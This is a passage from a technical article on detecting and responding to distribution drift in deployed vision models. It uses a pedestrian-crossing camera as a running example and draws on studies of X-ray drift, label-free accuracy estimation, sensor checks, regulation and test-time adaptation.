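The earlier hospital evidence concerns a change in patients, not in the sensor. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) analysed 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. From March 2020, COVID-19 brought in patients with an unfamiliar pattern of lung damage, while people with other diseases stayed away.

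The researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier 30-day period, with a 30-day gap between the two periods. They applied MMD to a combination of the classifier's 14 outputs and an embedding from a separate encoder. The test detected the first wave of the pandemic after a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC remained stable.

A stable AUROC does not prove that the drift was harmless. COVID-19 was not among the classifier's 14 findings, so AUROC could not measure failures to recognise the new disease. Software had also extracted the labels used to calculate AUROC from radiologists' reports, and a change in patients could affect that software's accuracy too. When the researchers raised the share of images from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, which hid larger changes in F1 for some individual diseases.

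Sample size had a large effect on detection. To simulate drift, Kore and colleagues replaced part of a random sample with images of men only. With 500 images per sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half the sample. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%. The type of patient also mattered. With 4,000 images, replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The camera at the crossing, keeping one frame every 30 seconds, would collect that many in about a day and a half, although they would all show the same weather.

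### Estimating accuracy without labels

An estimate of the model's accuracy would be more useful to the operator than a measure of distance. The simplest estimates use confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods. In the table, the model was right on 90% of labelled frames from installation, with an average confidence of 93%. This week's frames are unlabelled, with an average confidence of 85%.

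| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | This week's average | 85% |
| Difference of confidences | Old accuracy minus the fall in confidence, 90 − (93 − 85) | 82% |
| Average thresholded confidence | Find the confidence that 90% of the labelled frames exceeded, then count this week's frames above it (say 78%) | 78% |

All three assume that the relation between confidence and correctness has not changed, but noise can change it. If grain hides a pedestrian in a dark coat, the frame may resemble an empty street, and the model may output "no pedestrian" with 98% confidence. That raises the estimated accuracy even though the prediction is wrong.

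In Flühmann and colleagues' tests on X-rays, the accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 percentage points on average for images from the training collection and by about 5 points for other collections. When the researchers increased the share of images that the model handled badly, the estimates fell, but by less than the accuracy did. All the methods failed when the share of sick patients changed. The researchers also estimate missed cases and false alarms separately, which would suit the crossing, where missing a pedestrian is worse than a false alarm. Li and Kamnitsas (2026) pursue a similar goal in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* by correcting the confidence for each class separately, because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

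Another approach gives more weight to old labelled frames that resemble the new ones, as WATCH does, and computes accuracy on the weighted set. This assumes that a given input still has the same probability of each correct answer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common to such methods. It fails if faint, grainy smudges used to be shadows but are now often people. The reference data must also contain frames like the new ones. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Kivimäki, 2025) lists both conditions as limits of a method that gave the best estimates in over 900 tests on census data. A sensor that has become noisier than it ever was in the reference period violates the second condition, because no weighting of the old frames can represent the new ones.

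Performance estimates can be least accurate when a detector is failing severely, which is when the operator most needs them. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained each radar detector on one recording from a three-day series on the Chinese coast and tested it on the other 70. They averaged the estimation errors so that rare severe failures counted as much as common mild ones. The three methods that estimate performance from the detector's confidence were wrong by 27 to 32 percentage points, mostly because they missed the severe failures.

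Zang and colleagues' own method was wrong by about 4 points, and a refined version by about 2. The method compares the model's outputs with the known proportions of the classes. Suppose 30% of the labelled frames at the crossing showed a pedestrian, and the model now finds one in only 5%. If the true share is still 30%, the model must be wrong on at least 25% of frames. The method relies on the true share staying the same, which it would not during a school holiday. It can also miss errors that cancel out, such as when the model reports one false pedestrian for every real one it overlooks. The radar detectors performed worse because of changing echoes from the sea, not noise from the receiver, so the figures do not show how well the method would work with an ageing sensor.

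### Testing for harm without an estimate

Some methods skip the estimate and test only for harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* defines a shift as harmful when the model's running average loss exceeds its normal level by more than a tolerance the operator chooses in advance.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement instead of loss. They train the model's last layer as a probability distribution and draw many slightly different sets of answers from it. On a batch of normal inputs, they count how often each set differs from the model's usual answers and record the highest rate. They repeat this on many batches to find the normal range. After deployment, the monitor raises an alarm if the highest rate in a new batch exceeds, say, 95% of the normal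 values.

The monitor does not need the training data after deployment. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, it detects harmful shifts and raises no alarm on harmless ones. Neither property is certain to hold for sensor noise. If noise removes a pedestrian from the picture, all the drawn answers may agree that the street is empty. Conversely, varying the last layer also varies its task-null directions, so a large harmless drift could cause disagreement.

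### A warning signal that weakened with noise

Output monitors can fail as noise grows. Priyadershi and Frtunikj showed this in *Lost in Fog* (May 2026) by testing Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter driving model that plans a car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains the plan in a sentence. They added noise to the camera images in 1,996 driving scenes and treated a change in the explanation as a warning. They classed a result as unsafe if the path differed by more than 5 metres from the path planned with clean images.

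The table gives the noise $\sigma$ in brightness steps. AUROC here is the probability that an unsafe case gets a stronger warning than a safe one. The last column combines the share of unsafe cases with the share the warning missed.

| $\sigma$ | AUROC | Unsafe cases with a warning | Safe cases with a warning | Scenes that were unsafe without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.873 | 79% | 4% | 4% |
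| 30 | 0.744 | 60% | 11% | 19% |
| 50 | 0.717 | 62% | 19% | 23% |
| 70 | 0.681 | 63% | 27% | 26% |

Much of the loss came at noise levels between 10 and 30, the range closest to what a real camera might produce at high gain. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that under heavy noise the model writes plausible sentences from learned language patterns, while its path is based on the damaged image. The explanations sounded equally certain with clean and noisy images.

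Based on the paper's formula, the 5-metre limit seems to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path. If so, it corresponds to only about 0.6 metres per point. The average error relative to the path the car actually took rose only from 2.00 metres with clean images to 2.30 metres at the highest noise level.

The warning also requires a clean copy of each noisy frame, which a deployed camera cannot supply. The researchers propose comparing explanations from consecutive frames instead, but have not tested this. It would work better for sudden faults than for slow ageing, because two consecutive frames from an old sensor are equally noisy.

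### Early warnings or output monitors

The main argument for using embedding alarms as early warnings is their sensitivity. In the X-ray study, the embedding monitor detected twice as many of the mildest changes as the output monitor. The harmless and harmful parts of the movement also tended to grow together as the alterations became stronger, so even an alarm caused mostly by task-null movement could precede a loss of accuracy. That would help with a fault that keeps getting worse, such as accumulating hot pixels, but not with a firmware update, which is a one-time change that affects every frame. No study here followed a sensor long enough to show that the alarm comes before the harm.

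Kore and colleagues argue more modestly for using an embedding alarm only to decide when to pay for new labels. The alarm can also show that an existing labeled set is out of date. Suppose the model is right on 95% of day frames and 80% of night frames, and the city checks it every month on 90 day frames and 10 night frames, for an expected score of 93.5%. If the camera's schedule changes so that half of its frames are taken at night, the true accuracy falls to 87.5%, but the monthly check still gives about 93.5%.

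Output monitors raise fewer alarms than embedding monitors over changes that don't affect the head's output, and in the X-ray study they predicted the Brier score better. They can still react to harmless changes, since a new bus route changes the number of detected pedestrians without making the model worse. An embedding measure that reflects the task could perform closer to output monitors. One candidate is the variance between classes, which tracked accuracy closely in Bao and colleagues' tests of CLIP, but computing it requires labels or the model's own guesses.

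Badea and colleagues recommend running both monitors and checking them against labels when the labels arrive. At the crossing, the embedding monitor is worth keeping because grain can hide a pedestrian from the model. A week of such misses looks the same as a quiet week in the model's outputs, but the embeddings of noisy frames may still differ from those of an empty street.

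## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding to it

An alarm from the embedding monitor at the crossing could mean that the sensor has become noisier, that the lens is dirty or that the street has changed. The operator cannot tell which from the embeddings alone, because different causes can move them in the same way. The operator needs a further observation whose result would depend on the cause.

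In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) describe a thought experiment in which a model's errors rise after someone replaces its sensor. The errors are regular enough to suggest that the embeddings no longer suit the task. Recalibration then reveals that the new sensor adds a constant offset. Correcting the offset restores the old pattern of errors, so changing the model would have been the wrong repair. The framework is conceptual and the paper reports no experiments, but one of its rules is useful here. If no available observation can distinguish between the explanations, the verdict should be "undetermined".

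### Checks that separate the sensor from the street

The easiest check is to re-encode the frames saved on installation day, which rules out a change in the model. The other checks concern the sensor.

A dark frame, taken with the lens covered, records only the sensor's own fixed pattern and random noise. Subtracting one dark frame from another cancels the fixed pattern and leaves random noise, with √2 times the standard deviation it has in a single frame because both frames contribute. If the difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 brightness steps, the random noise in one frame has a standard deviation of about 3. If the pixels within a single dark frame vary with a standard deviation of 5, the fixed pattern has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2 - 3^2} = 4$.

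A flat field is a picture of an evenly lit surface, such as a white panel held close to the lens. It shows differences in sensitivity between pixels, and dirt appears as soft shadows. Both checks normally need a technician at the pole. A thermal camera with an internal shutter is easier to check, because it could save a frame each time the shutter closes, without a visit. The shutter usually sits behind the lens, though, so these frames would not show dirt on the glass.

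A calibration target is an object in the camera's view that should always look the same, for example a board with grey, black and white areas on a wall opposite the camera. The grey area shows the noise, the edges show the sharpness, and the board's position shows whether the mount has moved. The operator has to keep the board clean and compare pictures taken in similar light. When comparing embeddings of the board, it is safer to crop it and encode it separately, because a vision transformer mixes information from the rest of the image into every patch.

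A second sensor on the same scene helps because a change in the scene should affect both. The public intersection in Dresden that Wan and colleagues use has five thermal cameras, a camera that records both heat and visible light, a lidar and a radar. Embeddings from different kinds of sensor are not comparable, but the operator can compare the sensors' alarms or pedestrian counts. If only the ordinary camera's results change, that camera is the likely cause. This reasoning fails when the sensors share a problem. Fog can affect several at once, and two cameras of the same age may grow noisier together.

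The operator can also estimate noise from live frames by subtracting consecutive frames in places where nothing moves, such as a wall. As with dark frames, the subtraction cancels the fixed pattern, so the operator has to find hot pixels by averaging many frames and looking for dots that stay in place. Noise varies with brightness, and the camera's own noise reduction can hide it, so the estimate should use frames taken at similar light levels, and raw readings if the camera can supply them.

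A neural network trained to score a camera's general health may be a poor substitute for measuring the noise. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) added 12 kinds of damage to ten driving videos at five strengths and compared a network's health score with a score computed from the damage applied. The correlation was 0.77 for underexposure and 0.73 for motion blur, but −0.16 for sensor noise, where the network's score stayed almost flat as the noise grew. The network also gave undamaged clips an average of only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was one baseline model tested on ten scenes, so better networks may well exist.

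Logs are easy to keep and can help identify the cause of an alarm. If an alarm begins on the night of a firmware update, the update is a likely cause. If the alarm disappears when the operator compares only frames with the same gain and temperature, the cause is probably a change in operating conditions rather than permanent wear.

| Check | If the street changed | If the sensor changed | What it can miss |
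|---|---|---|---|
| Dark frames | No difference | More grain or new bright dots | Dirt, blur |
| Flat field | No difference | New shadows or uneven sensitivity | Blur |
| Calibration target | Looks the same in the same light | Grainier, blurred or out of place | Damage in other parts of the frame |
| Second sensor | Both sensors' results change | One sensor's results change | Problems that affect both sensors |
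| Noise from live frames | No lasting difference | Rises at the same gain, temperature and brightness | Fixed patterns, noise that the camera removes |
| Logs | No matching event | Often a matching repair, update or change in gain | Slow ageing |

### Measuring the direction of noise

None of these checks shows how much of the embedding drift comes from noise. One way to estimate this is to add noise to old frames and record how their embeddings shift. The procedure below combines standard parts but is untested.

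1. Choose several hundred well-spaced reference frames and encode them.
2. Add noise of a known strength to each frame, encode it again, and repeat with fresh noise several times.
3. Average all the movements from the original embeddings to the noisy ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this the noise direction $u$.
4. Subtract the centre of the reference window from the centre of the monitoring window to get the observed shift $s$.
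5. Calculate the share of the squared shift that lies along the noise direction:

$$\text{share} = \frac{(s \cdot u)^2}{\|s\|^2}$$

If the observed shift $s$ is $(3, 4)$ and the noise direction $u$ is $(1, 0)$, then $s \cdot u$ is 3 and the squared length of the shift is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. The share is $3^2/25$, or 36%. The other 64% is at right angles to the noise direction, so something besides this kind of noise must have moved the embeddings.

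Whether 36% is a lot depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a shift in a random direction would put 50% along $u$ on average, so 36% is no evidence of noise. In 768 dimensions the average would be 0.13%, so 36% would be far above chance. But changes in a street don't move embeddings in random directions either, so a better baseline is the share that the operator finds when comparing ordinary weeks from the first year, before the sensor has aged much. The sign also matters, because a shift of $(-3, 4)$ gives the same 36% even though the embeddings moved along $u$ in the opposite direction from noise.

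Engineers can check the size of the movement against the noise in the live frames. Suppose added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moved the centre by 1, and the shift grows with the square of that standard deviation, as it does for a smooth encoder. A movement of 3 along $u$ would then require added noise of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.17$. If the live frames show an increase equivalent to added noise of only 0.1, noise explains about a third of the movement along $u$.

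The result is reliable only if the simulated noise closely matches the real noise. Noise in a real camera passes through colour estimation, noise reduction and compression before it reaches the model, so the operator should add the simulated noise to raw readings and run them through the same processing. Hot pixels, random grain and blur each need a separate direction. The same noise may also move embeddings of busy streets differently from those of empty ones. If the average movement across frames is much shorter than the typical movement of a single frame, even after the repeats for each frame are averaged, no single direction describes the noise well.

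### Why nightfall defeats the procedure

At sunset, the street darkens and the camera raises its gain, so the scene and the noise change together. If darkness alone moves the embeddings 5 units along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the shift is $(3, 4)$, the same as in the example. Darkness then accounts for the whole shift, but the procedure still assigns 36% of it to the noise direction.

An operator who knew the darkness direction could separate the two effects. Writing the shift as $a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8)$ gives $a = 0$ and $b = 5$, so darkness alone explains the shift. But the operator can't get that direction from real night frames, because they also contain the extra noise. In Aher's recordings, for example, the camera used settings such as ISO 1600 at night and lower ISO values by day, so the difference between day and night clips mixes both effects. Darkening day frames on a computer avoids the extra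 noise but leaves out headlights, street lamps and the different people who are out at night.

Matching frames by conditions, as in continuous monitoring, is more reliable because both windows then include the ordinary effects of nightfall, so any growth in noise stands out.

### Identifying the type of shift in medical images

Hospitals face a similar problem when the images reaching a model change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for identifying whether the change is in how common a disease is (a prevalence shift), in the images themselves (a covariate shift), or in both. The method needs no labels for the new images.

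The method begins with two tests because they are suited to different shifts. KS tests on the model's outputs detect changes in prevalence well, while MMD on embeddings detects scanner changes well. On mammograms from 250 examinations, the output tests detected only 25% of scanner changes, while the embedding tests detected at least 80% with every encoder except an untrained one.

If either test raises an alarm, the method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the reference images to match it, and repeats the tests. Suppose 30% of the reference frames at the crossing contain a pedestrian, but the outputs suggest that only 10% of this week's frames do. The operator would draw a new reference set with 10% pedestrian frames. If its embeddings no longer differ from this week's, the drop in pedestrians can explain the alarm. If they still differ, the images themselves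 have changed. In that case, a difference in outputs that disappears after resampling indicates that prevalence has changed too.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs by varying the mix of patients, scanners and hospitals in samples from public collections. The method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 89% of scanner and image-source changes with about 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. When prevalence shifted together with other changes, it was correct 85% of the time on average with 1,000 images.

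Encoders trained without labels, including one trained only on everyday photographs, usually detected these changes better than the encoder inside the diagnostic model. An encoder trained for a diagnosis may discard image details that don't help with that diagnosis, even if those details reveal a new scanner. An operator with computing power to spare could therefore run a second, general-purpose encoder only for monitoring.

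However, the method cannot tell whether the sensor or the scene has changed. It classes both a new scanner and a new group of patients as covariate shifts, so at the crossing it would give the same result for a noisier sensor as for a sudden increase in electric scooters. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded information about patients, and the equivalent for a camera would be the logs and sensor checks described above. Their tests also compared different machines and did not cover changes in a single machine as it aged.

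### A classifier for camera faults

Wan and colleagues took a more direct approach in VALISENS by training a classifier to identify the fault from the camera image. Its classes include bad weather, a lens blocked by dirt, ice or fogging, and permanent defects of the image sensor. The training images came from reliability tests, public driving datasets and faults the researchers created deliberately.

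They compared four models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare fault counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.981 | 97.2% | 9.2 |
| MViT | 0.978 | 96.7% | 10.0 |
| Swin | 0.918 | 90.8% | 10.7 |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 84.2% | 74.0 |

The project chose MViT despite its slightly lower score because it worked better on datasets it had not been trained on. The paper gives no figures for that comparison. They matter because images of different faults came partly from different collections, so a classifier could score well by recognising the collection rather than the fault, much as some networks dated photographs by their scenery.

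At 97.2% accuracy, classifying one frame every 30 seconds would produce about 80 errors among the 2,880 frames in a day. Requiring the same fault in many frames over several minutes would remove isolated errors, but not a misclassification that persists as long as the scene stays the same.

In the project's road tests, a leaf on the lens, one of the faults the classifier targets, more than halved the detector's score. The classifier does not target slowly growing noise, so an embedding monitor could complement it by detecting changes that fit none of its classes.

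### Matching the response to the cause

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models deteriorate, compares applying the same correction to every problem with treating a patient without a diagnosis. In an example from Roschewitz and colleagues, adjusting the output probabilities can be enough if a disease has become more common, but can make them much worse if a new scanner caused the change in outputs.

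| Likely cause | Response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt, ice or fogging | Clean or dry the lens | The problem returns if the housing leaks |
| Moved camera or changed geometry | Realign and recalibrate the camera | Old reference frames no longer match the view |
| New hot pixels | Update the list of defective pixels | Faint defects remain |
| Strong random noise | Add lighting, denoise the frames or replace the sensor | Denoising can erase small or faint pedestrians |
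| New firmware | Restore the old version | The old version may have security flaws |
| More or fewer pedestrians | Adjust the output probabilities | Harmful if the images have changed too |
| New kinds of road user | Label new frames, then refit the head or retrain the model | The model may get worse at familiar cases |
| Unknown cause, possible harm | Hand over to a person or stop using the output | The fallback may be slow or expensive |

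Refitting the head means training only the last part of the model on newly labelled frames. This takes less compute than retraining the whole model, but it works only if the embeddings still contain the information the head needs. If noise makes a pedestrian in a dark coat and an empty pavement produce the same embedding, no head can separate them. If the pedestrian is no longer distinguishable in the frame itself, retraining the encoder cannot help either, and the repair has to start with the sensor or the lighting.

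Retraining on damaged images is risky because a model fitted to frames from a dirty lens may do worse once the lens is clean. In a hospital study that Guan and colleagues review, repeated updates raised the number of false alarms, and retraining on the full history worked better than updating with recent data alone. After any repair, the operator needs a new reference window and a new set of labelled frames, because a denoiser or a replacement sensor will move the embeddings even if it works perfectly.

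A second sensor can keep the system running in the meantime, but it may not do everything equally well. On Wan and colleagues' roadside images, combining ordinary and thermal cameras raised the detection score at night from 49.9 to 53.3 out of 100. By day it lowered the score from 63.0 to 59.9, although it found a larger share of the pedestrians. At a crossing where the camera extends the green light for slow walkers, the simplest fallback is a fixed green phase long enough for everyone, which requires no perception.

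### Choosing a response on a budget

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (March 2026) automates the choice. The controller combines MMD on the embeddings with changes in the model's uncertainty and calibration, and estimates the probabilities of four situations: no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in the correct answers, and drift confined to a subgroup. It then chooses among seven actions with fixed costs:

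| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Adjust the output probabilities | 0.2 |
| Hand selected cases to a person | 0.3 |
| Adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs | 1 |
| Return to an earlier, validated model | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each |

For each action, the controller multiplies the expected benefit in each situation by the probability of that situation, adds up the results and subtracts a weighted cost. None of the seven actions involves the sensor, but the same calculation could include a cleaning visit. Suppose the operator of the crossing estimates a 60% chance that the lens is dirty and a 40% chance that the street has changed. A visit costs 3 and has a benefit of 10 if the lens is dirty, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3. Refitting the head costs 4 and has a benefit of 8 if the street has changed, so its expected value is 0.4 × 8 −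 4 = −0.8, which ranks it below the visit.

A safety check limits these choices. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs, measures the error rate and adds a margin for chance. With $n$ labels, the margin at a given step is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\,\delta_t}}$$

where $\delta_t$ is that step's portion of the total allowed probability of failure, 5% in the experiments. If the error rate plus the margin stays at or below 20%, the controller may choose a cheap action. Otherwise it hands cases to a person and schedules a return to an earlier model or retraining, with a minimum waiting time between such interventions.

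The check needs many labels. By this formula, even if the model gets every sampled case right, the controller needs 180 labels at the first step to bring the bound down to 20%. At step 1,000 it needs 371, because $\delta_t$ shrinks over time. The controller can reuse recent labels. Labels also arrive late (after 50 steps in the experiments), so the check doesn't cover the most recent steps and could miss a new problem, such as a leaf that has just landed on the lens.

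The researchers tested the controller on three streams of images. The table shows the results for tissue images from a sequence of hospitals. A violation is a step at which the error rate exceeded 20%.

| Method | Total cost | Violations | Recovery time (steps) | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 71% |
| Hand over uncertain cases | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 74% |
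| Controller without safety check | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 78% |
| Controller with safety check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 81% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 77% |
| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 79% |

In the other two streams, the full controller had 1 and 0 violations, compared with 63 and 52 for alarms alone. In all three streams, it cost about half as much as continuous adaptation.

However, these figures don't fit the paper's definitions. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps after the start of drift until the error rate is at or below 20%. A run with no violations should therefore have a recovery time of zero, not 62, and a recovery time of 210 steps should come with at least 210 violations, not 46. The cost is also surprisingly low, since 24.6 units would cover only 492 labels even if the controller did nothing else. The design is a useful template for making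 decisions, but the reported advantage needs confirmation, ideally on a stream from an ageing sensor.

### Rules for vehicles and medical devices

If a sensor's noise slowly rises beyond what its model can handle, the problem can fall under either of two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics, such as a dead image sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but cannot handle the conditions, such as a detector that misses people in glare. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

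In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated lane keeping systems to detect conditions that shorten their sensors' range and to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 medical devices with AI by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues. The FDA's final guidance from December 2024 describes how a manufacturer can get specified future changes to a model authorised in advance. These could include retraining for a new scanner. A change that was not authorised in advance may need a new review. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect and manage drift, but the request itself did not require anyone to monitor a device.

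In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began examining whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. When it closed the first stage of the inquiry, NHTSA reported that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.

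According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the inquiry moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage, on 18 March 2026 and focuses on whether the system that detects degradation alerts drivers with enough time to respond. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, and says an update Tesla made after that death would have affected only three of them. It also quotes the regulator's concern that gaps in Tesla's data and labels may have led to under-reporting. The crashes involved glare, fog and dust rather than ageing sensors, but a car with a worn sensor would also need to recognise that its camera is no longer reliable.

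On 2 July 2026 the regulator asked Tesla for further information in a letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), counts 24 requests with a deadline of 12 August. One concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The regulator is also looking into a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the degradation warning from red to yellow and removed the sound. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the inquiry as continuing in October 2026 and covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. There was no news of a recall or a closure by early December.

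## Models that update themselves in the field

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives, to keep it accurate as conditions change. The possible benefit is large, because severe noise can remove most of the accuracy of an encoder such as CLIP, and a frozen model cannot recover any of it. But each update changes the encoder, which adds encoder drift to the embedding drift. Each new embedding then depends on both the noise in the current frame and all the earlier frames used to update the model.

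### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a stored mean from its inputs and divides by a stored standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values in the range it met in training. The simplest form of adaptation re-estimates these statistics from recent frames. If $b$ is the mean of the current batch, a common update for the stored mean is

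$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,b$$

Suppose $m$ starts at 0 and a noisy period moves the batch mean from 0 to 1. The stored mean rises to 0.1 after one batch, 0.19 after two and $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$ after ten. This helps while the noise lasts, because the layer removes more of the shift with each batch. When the noise ends, the stored mean is 0.65 too high for clean frames. The error shrinks by a tenth with each clean batch and takes 25 batches to fall below 0.05. At one frame every 30 seconds and 64 frames per batch, that is about 13 hours. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) uses a slower rate of 0.05. At that rate, the stored mean reaches only 0.40 after ten noisy batches, but the error then takes 41 clean batches to fall below 0.05.

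Batch statistics also depend on the scene, and small batches estimate them poorly. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) took a network trained on photographs and tested it on clip art, paintings and sketches. Using each batch's own statistics lowered its accuracy from 54.7% to 49.6% with batches of ten images, but only to 54.4% with batches of 64. Most vision transformers have no batch normalisation layers, so this mechanism does not affect them.

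### Training on the model's own predictions

A second mechanism trains the model during use. *Tent* (2020) introduced a widely copied version that makes the model more confident. It minimises the entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Tent changes only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, along with their statistics.

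For a model with two possible answers, let $a$ be the score for "pedestrian" and $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ its probability. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $a$ is $-a\,p(1-p)$, so a training step of size $\eta$ that lowers entropy adds $\eta\,a\,p(1-p)$ to the score. This moves any nonzero score further from zero, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

All frames share the same parameters, so updates driven by common answers can also change rare ones. Suppose nine empty frames each have a score of −1, one frame with a pedestrian has a score of 1, and the update can only shift all ten scores together. If $\eta = 1$ and each update is the average of the ten frames' steps, the first update lowers every score by 0.16. After six updates the pedestrian frame's score is below zero, and from then on that frame also pushes the model towards "no pedestrian".

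Mint, the method that Bao and colleagues designed to counter variance collapse, spreads the predicted classes apart instead. It processes each batch as follows:

1. Encode the images and assign each one to the class that CLIP predicts.
2. Update a running average of all embeddings and one for each predicted class.
3. Adjust the encoder's normalisation parameters so that embeddings move away from the overall average and towards the average of their predicted class. To reduce random error, Mint averages the direction of this step over all batches so far.
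4. Classify the images, then restore the original encoder but keep the running averages.

The table gives accuracy at the highest severity. Each collection used a different version of CLIP.

| Images | CLIP, 15 corruptions | Mint, 15 corruptions | CLIP, Gaussian noise | Mint, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 59.0% | 71.0% | 35.5% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.8% | 44.1% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
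| ImageNet-C | 39.6% | 47.0% | 27.4% | 33.0% |

Mint beat the best rival method by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points on average and worked almost as well on one image at a time. It took 67 seconds to process 10,000 images, while plain CLIP took 21 seconds.

In these tests Mint adapted to each corruption separately, so they don't show how it would behave over years. Restoring the encoder stops errors from building up in the weights, but the running averages can still retain them. Mint also gradually replaces CLIP's text description of each class with the average embedding of the images it assigned to that class. With the published setting, the description's weight falls to a half after 10,000 images and a tenth after 90,000. The camera at the crossing would reach 90,000 images in a month. If Mint regularly classifies pedestrians in dark coats as empty pavement, their embeddings will become part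 of the average it uses to recognize empty pavement.

### How errors feed back

Many adaptation methods try to limit such errors with two copies of the model. A teacher labels the incoming frames and a student trains on those labels. After each step, the teacher's weights move a small part of the way towards the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

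With the usual $\beta = 0.999$, the teacher changes slowly, but the direct contribution of the original weights still falls to $0.999^n$ after $n$ steps, or 0.7% after 5,000. Averaging delays but does not prevent the feedback loop that Sójka and colleagues describe, in which wrong labels degrade the student, the student's updates degrade the teacher, and the teacher then produces worse labels.

The end point is collapse, which Hoang and colleagues define as the state in which the model no longer predicts some classes that still occur. They reproduced it with 6,000 points drawn equally from two normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, each with a variance of 1. A simple classifier estimated both distributions and kept updating the estimates from its own labels. It stayed accurate when left alone, but when the researchers changed 10% of its correct second-class labels to the first class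 at every step, the first class gradually absorbed the second. The first class ended with a mean of 1, a variance of 2 and every point assigned to it.

A real image classifier collapsed in a similar way, labelling nearly all animals as deer and nearly all vehicles as aeroplanes. Classes whose embeddings started close together were the most likely to merge. At the crossing, the model might start labelling cyclists as pedestrians before it labelled either as background.

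### Streams of millions of images

Standard tests can miss collapse because they are short or because they restore the original model after each type of corruption, a practice that *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) therefore built streams of 7.5 million images in which one artificial corruption fades out while another grows. They kept the difficulty of each stream constant and counted a model as collapsed once it did worse than the same model without adaptation. The table gives average accuracy over nine streams per difficulty level.

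| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Statistics of the current batch only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA, which penalises distance from the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

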